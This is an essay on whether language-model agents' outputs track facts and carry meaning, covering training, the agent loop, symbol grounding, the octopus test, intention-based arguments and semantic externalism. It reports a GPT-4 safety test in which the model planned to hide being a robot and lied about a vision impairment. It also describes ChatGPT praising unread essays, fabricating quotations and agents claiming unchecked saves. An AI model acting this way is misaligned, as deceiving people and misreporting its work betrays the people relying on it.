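# Surface coherence and meaning in language-model agents

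## What coherence is, what meaning is, and how a language-model agent works

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. It produces essays, answers and computer code by repeatedly adding a new piece to the text and estimating again. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web or writing to a disk. The result comes back as text, which the model uses to choose the next action.

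A language-model agent's output usually fits what came before it. Philosophers, linguists and engineers disagree about whether the output is also connected to the things it is about, and the disagreement matters in practice now that the output can delete a file or place an order. They often treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether a model's output means anything apart from the meaning readers give it. The second is whether the output changes as it should when the facts change.

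### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the training objective as

L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

U is the training text, uᵢ is the token at position i, and k is the number of earlier tokens the model uses. Θ is the set of model parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Current models have from millions to more than a trillion of them. P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the parameters to increase this sum, which is equivalent to decreasing its negative, the cross-entropy loss.

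The simplest language model, a bigram model, predicts the next word by counting which words have followed the previous one. Suppose that "been" occurs ten times in a small collection of e-mails, followed seven times by "saved", twice by "deleted" and once by "moved". The model then sets P(saved | been) to 0.7 and gives "deleted" 0.2 and "moved" 0.1. The loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, when the next word is "saved", and −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, when it is "moved". The average loss over the ten cases is 0.80. A model that gave "saved" 0.9 and the other two words 0.05 each would have a higher average loss, 0.97, because its loss on each of the rarer words would be about 3.00. Training therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the text. According to Wiegmann, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models*, a neural network also learns the distribution of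 continuations, given enough cases with the same context and different continuations.

Large models do not count word pairs. A neural network takes in a long stretch of earlier tokens and computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The longer context greatly affects what a model predicts. If it contains the line "disk full", people seldom go on to report a successful save, so a well-trained model gives such a report a lower probability. But the training objective only compares predicted tokens with actual ones and has no term for the disk itself. Whatever a model learns about disks, it learns because that helped it predict tokens.

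During training, a language model's context is always real text, even where the model's own guess was wrong. When the model is used, including in an agent, it has to build on its own earlier output, so if it writes an unfounded sentence, the next sentence has to fit with that one.

### What later training adds

Training on raw text yields a base model, which may follow a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. Developers then train it further. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss function but different data. The model now learns from examples that pair instructions with good responses, problems with worked solutions, and requests with the right tool call. According to van Duijn and colleagues, this stage introduces the tool use that agents depend on.

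Preference tuning comes next. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to approximate those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the preference data, without a reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, developers increasingly use judgements from a stronger model instead.

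The aims at this stage include making fewer false statements and being more polite, so the model is no longer trained only to predict the next word of an existing text. How much this training helps the output match the facts depends on what the rater can check. A rater who knows the capital of Australia can mark down a wrong answer, but one who has only a transcript can't tell whether "the file has been saved" is true, and so has no reason to mark it down when it's false.

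### The agent loop

For van Duijn and colleagues, an agent of this kind is the sum of two parts, a language model and a harness. The harness is ordinary program code that assembles the model's input, runs the tools that the model calls for, and returns the results. A request to correct a date in a file called report.txt might go through the loop like this:

1. **Instruction.** The harness places the user's request in the model's context, along with a description of the available tools.
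2. **Action.** The model continues the text with a command to write the corrected version to report.txt. The harness recognises the command and runs it.
3. **Change in the environment.** The operating system stores the new version, or fails to, say because the disk is full.
4. **Observation.** The harness adds the result to the context, again as text.
5. **Next action.** The model continues the longer context, with another command or with a reply to the user.

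At step 2 the model has only produced text; other software touches the disk. A survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, makes the gap explicit by describing the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of acting without a full view of the situation. The environment has a true state s. The agent has a belief state b, its working picture of s ("belief" is a technical term here and settles nothing about minds). For a goal g, one turn of the loop runs, in outline:

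- plan: pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g)
- action: aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ)
- new true state: sₜ₊₁, drawn from the probabilities T(sₜ, aₜ)
- observation: oₜ₊₁ = Z(sₜ₊₁, bₜ, aₜ)

The agent then updates its memory and belief state from the action, the observation and any reward. The formulas for the plan and the action don't include the true state, which can affect the next action only through what the environment returns. Lin and colleagues sort agents' errors by the step of the loop at which they arise. In one of their examples, a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the lights as they were because of network delay or a system error.

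### Surface coherence and tracking

An output has surface coherence when it fits the text before it in grammar, topic, style and expected next step, whether or not it is true. An output tracks a fact when it would change appropriately if the fact changed. Anyone can judge coherence from the transcript, but judging tracking requires comparing at least two cases, one in which the fact holds and one in which it does not.

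Suppose that the agent issues the save command and writes "The file has been saved" before any result comes back. A report of success is likely at this point because the context contains a request to save and a command to save. The context would be identical if the disk were full and the save failed, so the model would give the sentence the same probability. Therefore, even when the save succeeds and the sentence is true, the sentence does not track whether the file was saved.

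High accuracy does not show tracking either. An agent that always reports "The lights are off" after the command in Lin and colleagues' illustration is right in nine runs out of ten, but it is wrong every time the command fails.

Now suppose the harness returns the result before the model writes its report. If the result is "write error: no space left on device", a claim of success no longer fits the context, and the coherent continuation is a report of failure. Coherence produces tracking here because the fact changes the observation, which changes the context, which changes the sentence. Any of these links can break. For example, some tools return "OK" after accepting the data but before the disk has stored it. The agent's sentence then tracks the tool's message but may not track the disk, so when we claim that an agent tracks something, we have to specify what.

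Coherence and tracking can combine in four ways:

| | Tracks whether the save succeeded | Does not track it |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | "The file has been saved" after a success, "The save failed because the disk is full" after a failure | "The file has been saved" in both cases |
| **Not coherent** | In answer to a friendly question, a bare "0" after a success and a bare "28" after a failure | "Purple the of Tuesday" in both cases |

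The bare numbers look odd in a conversation, but a programmer who knows the error codes could use them. The coherent report written without checking the disk is more troublesome, because when the disk has room, it is word for word the same as the report of an agent that checked.

### Having meaning and tracking the facts

When a language model writes "The file has been saved", any reader of English can understand it. The dispute is over whether the sentence, or the internal states that led to it, would mean anything without readers, a question that goes back to Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem of 1990. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a post for the Brains Blog, that people use "meaning" for mental content, for what a speaker means and for what words conventionally mean, among other things. Their own claims concern the content of internal states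 and of the outputs those states help cause. They add that a system can have states with content and still lack a mind, understanding and consciousness.

Even if a language-model agent's statements have meaning, they may not track what happened. Someone who writes "I saved the file" to a colleague out of habit, without checking, has written something meaningful, but they would have written the same thing if the save had failed. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), the paper behind the post, treats the capacity to get things wrong as part of what makes something a representation. Its example is neurons in the visual cortex that have the function of detecting edges. When one of them fires and there is no edge, it misrepresents the scene, which is possible only because its firing stands for an edge. By the same reasoning, "the file has been saved" can be false only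 if it means something.

Showing that an agent's reports track what happens does not settle whether they have meaning. Smoke carries information about fire because it varies with fire, but on the theories of representation that Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on, smoke by itself does not represent fire. Some system would have to use the smoke for the information it carries, and it would have to be possible for the smoke to be wrong. These theories trace that possibility of error to a history of selection or learning. A sceptic about meaning could therefore accept that an agent reports the outcome of every save correctly and still argue that its reports, like smoke, carry information without representing anything.

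The phrase "meaning-anchored output", for output tied to what it is about, is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the output has meaning or that it tracks what it is about. An engineer can test whether an agent tracks its saves by filling up the disk and reading the report, but no such test can settle whether the report has meaning, since that also depends on which theory of meaning is right. With agents, it is also unclear what would have the meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention the base model, a planning module, the whole assembly of model and tools, and the tool-using loop over time as candidates, and leave the question open.

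### Five notions of grounding

"Grounding" is the usual word for the tie between a representation and something that gives it meaning, and researchers have used it for quite different ties. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Notion | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world that it stands for | The word "Paris" and the city of Paris |
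| Sensorimotor | A concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and representations of kicking, or of the look of a pitch |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and the words "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | The understanding of one speaker and that of another | A listener asks for an ambiguous remark again, in other words |
| Epistemic | An expression and the information in a knowledge base | MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, searched a store of medical rules to suggest diagnoses of blood infections |

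They argue that only referential grounding answers the question about meaning. Sensorimotor grounding ties one representation to another inside the same system but doesn't explain how either came to be about footballs. Entries in a knowledge base must have meaning before anything else can get meaning from them, and two speakers who align their words rely on representations that each already has. Relational grounding is also open to the objection that indefinitely many networks of words are internally consistent, so consistency alone cannot determine which one fits the actual world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant but holds that the problem remains unsolved for language models.

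This elimination applies to meaning but not to tracking. When an agent looks up stock levels in a database, its answers track the database, and they also track the warehouse as long as somebody keeps the database current. This is epistemic grounding, and it may be all that matters to a person placing an order.

### World models and the four views

Some evidence on both questions comes from inside the networks. A world model represents the possible states of a domain and how actions or events change them. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a square on a game board is occupied, from a network's internal activations. An intervention is an edit to those activations that tests whether the output changes as researchers predict. A probe alone can mislead, because a property may be readable from the activations without playing any part in producing the output.

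There are four main views on whether language models produce meaning. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text produces form without meaning, because meaning connects expressions with what speakers intend to communicate. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that outputs can get meaning from their history and use. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), requires that a model's internal states have the right causal relations to the world and that a history of selection has given them the function of carrying information about it. A third view is that meaning lies in the relations between words, and a large body of text contains many of these relations. The fourth is that meaning requires learning from the world itself, through perception and action, and that text records too little of the world to replace them.

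## The view that the outputs are form without meaning

The claim that a machine can produce well-formed language without meaning is older than language models. It began as an argument about programs that manipulate symbols by rule, and its defenders have since adapted it to systems that learn from text.

### The Chinese Room and the dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself alone in a room, receiving questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. He uses a rulebook to choose his replies, identifying the characters only by their shapes. Readers outside can't tell his replies from a Chinese speaker's, but he understands none of them. He does everything a computer running the same rules would do, so Searle concluded that the computer would not understand Chinese either.

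According to the systems reply, the whole room understands Chinese, not the man in it. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recounts Searle's answer that he could memorize the rulebook, and so contain the whole system, but would still only be manipulating shapes. He thought a robot body would make no difference, since the computer inside it would be in the same position as the man in the room. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) draws a more cautious lesson, that Searle set the task of explaining how a system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not.

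In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) asked about meaning instead of understanding. Suppose you try to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition uses more words you don't know. Learning Chinese this way would be very hard as a second language, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something like it, using their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible as a first language. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols inside a system could get their meaning from anything other than more symbols. If they can't, they have meaning only through the people who read them, as words in a book do.

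The regress stops if the learner already knows enough words in some other way, as *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out. "Red" is probably one of these words. In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) describes asking university students what it means. They mention wavelengths or the cells of the eye, but a child can pick out red things without knowing about either. Harnad proposed grounding a basic vocabulary in the ability to recognise things by their sensory features. He expected neural networks, which he did not count as symbol systems, to help with this. A language model is a neural network, but it learns from text, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's problem therefore returns with vectors (lists of numbers) in place of symbols.

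### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), gave the argument its best-known modern form. By "form" they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. "Open the window!" evokes an intent about a real window, which is not itself a piece of language.

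A further relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs expressions with their standing meanings, which stay the same across uses. A listener works out the standing meaning and then uses the situation to infer what the speaker wants. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the standing meaning of the words doesn't include a hand tucked into a coat, so the listener has to infer it. Bender and Koller argue that a model trained only to predict text is given only the expressions, so it cannot learn either relation.

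In Bender and Koller's illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to cohere with what A wrote. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help her, because it can't connect the words "stick" and "bear" with anything.

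The story combines a claim of principle with a prediction. The claim is that no amount of text can teach a system meaning, however well it performs, and the prediction is that a text-trained system will eventually fail in practice, when somebody needs help with a new situation. Bender and Koller support the claim with an example in which a model reads all the code on GitHub in the programming language Java, without ever seeing a program's inputs and outputs, and must then execute a program. They admit that the test is unfair, because the training data lack what the task requires, and say that this is their point.

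### How the prediction has fared

Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a prompt. One continuation advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also had the model continue "Three plus five equals", and none of the five continuations gave eight. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

That forecast was wrong. Larger models trained only on text soon added small numbers correctly, and current chatbots handle both prompts easily. They also help with practical problems that nobody has written down in advance. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) cite the journalist Ezra Klein, who needed a camp for his children on two odd days. GPT-5 gave him almost a dozen options, all of them real, and he enrolled his children in one.

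This does not refute the claim of principle, because a modern chatbot is not in the octopus's position. The octopus overheard two people chatting, while a chatbot's training text includes survival guides and arithmetic textbooks. Developers also train chatbots on human judgements, and often on images, and connect them to search engines. Bender and Koller applied their argument only to systems trained purely on predicting text. They allowed that a model could learn some meaning from additional data. Even the tests programmers write for their code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, could in their view partly ground a learner equipped to interpret them.

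But the claim has lost some of its support. Bender and Koller explained GPT-2's useless advice by saying that it did not know what the prompt meant. If bad answers are evidence that a model does not know what words mean, good answers must be some evidence that it does. Bender and Koller did not always accept this. They said that if models trained on separate texts in two languages, with no translated examples, translated as well as models that had such examples, this might only show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If every success is treated this way, no performance could count against their in-principle claim, which then rests on their definition of meaning and on the argument that text contains too little information to learn it.

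The octopus's reply about the catapult closely resembles one that ChatGPT gave in a conversation Stone and Stojnić analyse. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays and asked which to show a literary agent. It called the first "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text, and later produced quotations that were not in the essays. The praise was a coherent reply to somebody sharing her work, but it wasn't based on anything in the essay. Still, a person who hadn't opened the link could have written the same sentence and meant it. The system lacked the text, which is different from lacking a grasp of English.

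Some evidence also bears on whether text contains enough information about intents. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which people share something to have it either recognised or evaluated. In six models from four families, a linear probe could detect from the internal activations which of the two the sender wanted. The probe also worked in base models, which had not yet been trained on human preferences. Three of the six models still failed to act on the difference by default, for example by criticising a project whose maker wanted it acknowledged. This is one preprint by an independent researcher, and its behavioural and causal tests concern one contrast between intents. Bender and Koller could also reply that the octopus picked up a reflection of the islanders' intents. But it is hard to maintain that text carries no usable signal about what people are trying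 to do with it.

### Stochastic parrots

Bender returned to the subject in 2021 in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, written with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper described a language model as stitching together linguistic forms from its training data, based on how likely they are to combine and without reference to meaning. Most of the paper was about harms, including the environmental cost of training, biases absorbed from huge collections of text, and readers' tendency to see a mind behind fluent prose. It became famous partly because Google, where several of the contributors worked, asked them to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru refused to comply without further discussion and left the company in the dispute that followed.

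The phrase combines two claims, that the text has no meaning behind it and that the model only recombines what it has read. A person can accept the first and reject the second. *Text generated by an LM is not grounded in communicative intent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is by someone who accepted for years that models lack meaning but denied that they are parrots, and who later provisionally revised that view. Experiments can address whether a model only recombines text, because that is a question about how the network works. Whether its text has meaning depends partly on what meaning requires.

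### The argument from intentions

The philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, take up that question of what meaning requires. Their argument has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain kinds of intentions.
2. Language models do not have those intentions.

It follows that their outputs have no literal meaning.

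The case for the premise about intentions starts with ambiguity. When a speaker, Sita, says "A bat is stuck in the window", whether she has said something about an animal or about sports equipment seems to depend on which she meant. Now suppose she has mistaken a cricket bat in the window for the animal. Everyone around her can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally take her to be talking about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is nevertheless false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though her listeners could reasonably have taken it only to mean a cricket bat.

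On this view, the meaning of other sentences also depends on what the speaker intends. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman. "Malik is quite tall" can be true of a five-year-old who is 130 centimetres tall if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds. If a model produced these sentences without intending anything, there would be no fact about who wore the glasses or how tall Malik had to be for the sentence to be true.

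These examples concern a choice between meanings that the words already have. To cover all outputs, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words don't even have standing meanings on their own. Sounds and marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and they have their English meanings only because of arbitrary conventions. Something therefore has to determine which conventions apply on a given occasion. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but can be about the back of a car in British English, and Sita's intention determines which variety she is speaking. But she can't mean whatever she likes. In Toronto she couldn't use the sentence to talk about the back of a car, because she would have no reason to expect anyone to understand her that way.

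Ordinary speakers seldom think about conventions, and children talk without having the concept of one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit attitudes. Sita has an implicit belief about "bat" if she has inner concepts that correspond to its meanings. She has an implicit intention to say that an animal is stuck if her thought about the animal explains why she says it.

The premise about models draws on how they process text. Software cuts the text into tokens according to how often strings of characters occur, so a token need not be a meaningful unit. The model represents each token as a vector, and the vector for "bat" is the same for both meanings. Similar networks can process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers marks them as language. Training rewards correct token predictions, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model, if it intends anything,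 intends to predict a token. When someone asks Sita for the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about trains and chooses words to express them, whereas a model computes probabilities for the next token, samples a token from them, and may give inconsistent answers to the same question.

Parts of this argument prove less than they seem to. Speech also reaches the ear as continuous sound, with pauses that need not fall between words, and listeners recover the words later. Two networks that share a design need not contain the same information after training on different data. A goal of predicting tokens doesn't by itself rule out other goals that help achieve it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a safety test in which GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out robots. The worker jokingly asked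 whether it was a robot. Prompted to write out its reasoning, GPT-4 wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

In this test, the model wrote a plan to deceive before it deceived, and the plan seems to explain the deception. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give intentions a similar explanatory role. They could answer that the plan is itself model output and needs an intention to give it meaning, so it cannot supply the intention behind the reply. The overall goal also came from a human-written prompt. The example therefore supports at most something analogous to a communicative intention.

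### Ersatz meaning

If the outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they seem meaningful and why people learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window". The ant has not said anything, but when Sita comes across the trail, she can't help reading it, and she will think of either an animal or a piece of sports equipment. She is in effect pretending that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the term "ersatz meaning" for the meaning a reader attributes through such a pretence.

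Readers of chatbots do the same. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model answers that a bat is a mammal with the ability to fly, only the animal sense of "bat" makes the answer relevant and true. The reader therefore assumes that sense and learns that some mammals can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the output has no meaning for the reader to discover, and that the reader instead chooses the interpretation most likely to add to their knowledge. The reader isn't learning from testimony, as they would be with a human speaker, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how the process produces knowledge.

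The account is compatible with reliable agents, since an agent's reports can match what is on the disk even if their meaning is ersatz. More strangely, it implies that a model's own notes, fed back to it by the harness during a long task, would lack even ersatz meaning if no person ever read them, because no reader would be pretending that they mean something. The notes could then affect the model's next action only through their form.

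### Whether "bat" has one vector

The claim about vectors is true only of a model's first step. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the program looks up a fixed vector for each token, its input embedding. Every later layer then changes the vector using information from the other tokens. In outline, leaving out some of the processing, the vector x at position i changes from layer l to layer l+1 like this:

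xᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + Σⱼ≤ᵢ αᵢⱼ V xⱼ⁽ˡ⁾

The sum runs over the token itself and all the tokens before it. V is a matrix the model learned in training, and the weights αᵢⱼ determine how much each of those tokens contributes. After "They explored the cave", the vector for "bat" takes in information from "cave", and after "She walked out to face the bowler", it gets information from "bowler". The vectors that lead the model to write "bat" also differ between the two conversations. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this processing as starting from initial vectors and generating new ones, which inform the output.

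So the sentence's encoding varies with context. The same is true of the name "Muhammad" in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example. They think a model could never use the name to refer to one particular customer, because millions of people share it and, in their view, the model has only one vector for it.

The objection still partly holds. If a text begins with "A bat is stuck in the window", the vectors are the same whichever kind of bat is meant, because nothing before the word distinguishes the two. Sita may have seen the animal before she speaks, but a model has only its context. If the context is ambiguous, the model may have no other state that resolves the ambiguity. An agent has an advantage here because a sensor reading or a search result can enter its context.

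Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that any set of vectors, including context-dependent ones, allows many interpretations. But the same is true of patterns of brain activity. On their own account, implicit belief requires inner units that correspond to the things represented and whose properties vary systematically with the properties of those things. Researchers would have to study a trained model's activations to find out whether it has such units, because the fact that "bat" has one input embedding does not settle the question.

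### The community that speaks English*

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's last argument responds to a comparison with photocopiers. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald observed that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the copier intends nothing, and suggested that a language model's output could get its meaning from its training text in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy has meaning only because copying preserves the meaning of the original. They argue that a language model is sensitive only to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility, not to whether its text is intelligible.

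To show this, they imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters and outputs as one trained on ours. They conclude that what the words mean makes no difference to the model.

However, what people write depends on what their words mean. Suppose that "hot" and "cold" swapped meanings and everything else stayed the same. People would warn each other that the kettle was cold, and recipes would call for a cold oven. The training text would change, and so would the model. The text could stay the same only if English speakers lived in a different world, perhaps one where freshly boiled kettles are cold, or had different things to say, or gave many other words new meanings that exactly compensated for the swap.

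Meaning affects a model through a chain of causes. It influences what people write, their writing determines the statistics of the text, and those statistics shape the model's parameters. Changing the meanings while holding the statistics fixed breaks this chain. The same reasoning would imply that a mercury thermometer is insensitive to temperature, because one can imagine the temperature changing while the mercury stays at the same height.

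Putnam made famous a way to change what words refer to while keeping both the world and the text the same. He pairs every object with another, lets each name refer to the partner of the object it used to name, and adjusts every predicate to match. If "Paris" now names a teapot, "is in France" applies to the partners of things that are in France. Every sentence is then true in exactly the situations in which it was true before, so people would have the same reasons to write it. But this changes only what the parts of sentences refer to, and it applies equally to human speech. It shows that the pattern of true sentences doesn't determine reference by itself, which is a real problem for anyone who wants to derive meaning from text alone, but not that a model is insensitive to what people were saying.

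### Whether meaning needs an intention

Stone and Stojnić reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, among others, by denying that meaning requires communicative intentions. They accept that there are good reasons to think chatbots lack such intentions, but argue that the social conventions and mechanical processes behind human speech are enough for meaning. People's words, too, can differ from what they have in mind. A person who says "Tuesday" when thinking of Thursday has still said something about Tuesday.

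Stone and Stojnić add that criticism of chatbots presupposes that their outputs have meaning. ChatGPT assured Guinzburg that it was reading "every word", and on their view one can call this false only if the sentence has its usual sense. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the sentence is false on its most natural reading, which is how they describe such errors themselves. Both sides would warn Guinzburg not to rely on the answer. They would disagree only about whether the output itself is false or only her interpretation of it.

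The case of Sita and the bat suggests that when a speaker has an intention, it can override the listeners' interpretation. It does not follow that words mean nothing when there is no such intention. A station's departure board can show that the 9:40 is cancelled even though no one composed or intended that message. If the general intentions of the people who built the board are enough to give the message meaning, the general intentions of a chatbot's developers might be too, though they control its sentences far less closely. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) takes an intermediate position, on which intentions may help determine what "this" or "she" refers to but may be only one way for words to get meaning, and a language model's words could get it in another. Externalists go further and hold that a word's history in a community can fix what it refers to.

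The argument is weakest for an agent's commands. Bender and Koller treat the meaning of a Java program as the function from inputs to outputs that the machine computes when it runs the code, and they note that the difference between standing meaning and speaker's meaning matters less for programs than for ordinary language. By that standard, the operating system determines what a command to delete report.txt means, and the command can delete the file without anyone intending or pretending anything.

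## The view that outputs get meaning from their history and use

Since the 1970s many philosophers of language have held that the meaning of a word depends partly on things outside the speaker, such as where the word came from and how other people use it. This view, called semantic externalism, matters for language models because critics usually object that the models lack something internal, whether experience, understanding or, in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, intentions.

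### How Luke refers to Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain externalism with the case of Luke, a logic student who first hears of the mathematician Peano from a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The article is wrong, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's. When Luke repeats the claim in a text to a friend, he says something false about Peano. So his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel and his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

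Luke could be wrong even to infer that people in Peano's day knew him as "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen, adapting a point of the philosopher Saul Kripke, suppose that both men went by "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and got their present names later. Luke would still be talking about Peano, because the history of the name connects him to Peano. Some people used it for Peano, others picked it up from them, and eventually it reached the article and Luke.

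Hilary Putnam made the same point about ordinary nouns by imagining Twin Earth, a planet that looks exactly like Earth but whose rivers contain a liquid with a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water", yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Other people's expertise can also settle what a word refers to. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the sentence is false, because they use "beech" for whatever trees experts call beeches.

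### A model as one more user of the name

Suppose a language model learns from the article Luke read and produces the same false sentence. The argument that text gives a model only form implies that the model's "Peano" refers to nobody. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that the shapes of words don't determine what they refer to. But the words in the training text also have a history of use, which Mandelkern and Linzen think can fix the reference even for a user who has no access to it. Luke himself is wrong about the history, since he thinks his use of the name leads back to whoever found the proof.

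The question is then whether the model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument that it does, but they think a chatbot's ordinary-looking conversation is some evidence for this. Membership may require drawing the usual inferences, such as from "elm" to "tree", but language models are best at connections between words. Mandelkern and Linzen also mention that Patrick Butlin thought in 2021 that externalism worked for chatbots but not for language models as such.

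One objection is that borrowing a reference requires an intention to defer. Kripke himself required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. If every borrower needs this intention, externalism has only weakened the required intention, and a model may still lack it. Mandelkern and Linzen argue against a stronger requirement, that speakers must intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, because it would wrongly imply that Luke is referring to Gödel. Luke's case does not count against the weaker requirement.

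It doesn't count in favour of it either. Luke is a person with ordinary intentions throughout, so his case can't show which of them he needed. The aardvark's owner took the extra step of starting a new use of the name, and perhaps reference passes on by default unless somebody does that. If so, a model that has learned to use "Peano" as its training text does would qualify without intending anything.

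Hattiangadi and Schoubye also think that deference explains only a few uses of ambiguous words. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and doesn't know which kind, she can report that someone said so, and the first speaker's intention settles what "bat" means. When she describes what she sees for herself, there is no earlier speaker whose intention could settle what her words mean. An agent that reports on a disk is like Sita in this second case, since no one has said anything about this disk before.

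### The dominant source of the information

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever give a different argument that AI systems can refer to things. As Mandelkern and Linzen report, Cappelen and Dever hold that the standard externalist theories don't fit such systems because the theories are biased towards human beings. They therefore try to remove the parts peculiar to humans. For names, they adapt the philosopher Gareth Evans's idea that we collect information about a person in something like a file, and that the file is about whoever is the dominant causal source of the information in it. A program that scores loan applications could then refer to an applicant without intending anything, because most of the information it holds under her name came from her.

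Tracing the source of a speaker's information can give a different result from tracing the history of the name. Luke got the name "Peano" from a chain that leads back to Peano, but his information about a proof in 1931 presumably comes from Gödel through a confused writer. If only the source of the information mattered, Luke might be thinking about Gödel. Chatbots make the same kind of mistake when they credit one scientist with another's discovery, and the two theories could imply different answers about whom the chatbot has misdescribed.

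The theory also needs more than causation to explain reference. A fox is the dominant cause of its footprints, and the footprints carry information about the fox, but they don't refer to it. So the theory has to explain what makes a body of information a file, which a system uses and could be wrong about. Leighton adds in *Do LLMs Speak?* that causal theories were designed for perception, and that applying them to models would require an account of how the link to the world survives as content passes from people who perceive things to speakers, then to texts, then to statistical training.

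Shared names are a further problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that a model could use "Muhammad" to refer to one particular customer. On the dominant-source theory, the difficulty is that what a model learns about the name in training comes from millions of men. If any of them is dominant, it is probably the prophet of Islam, not the customer whose parcel a shop's agent is writing about. But this assumes that the file contains everything the model has learned. An agent handling an order has the customer's record in its context, and the information in that record came from him. If the context is the file, he is clearly the source. A model that writes "Muhammad's parcel has arrived" without such a record refers to nobody, which seems the right result.

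### Derived meaning

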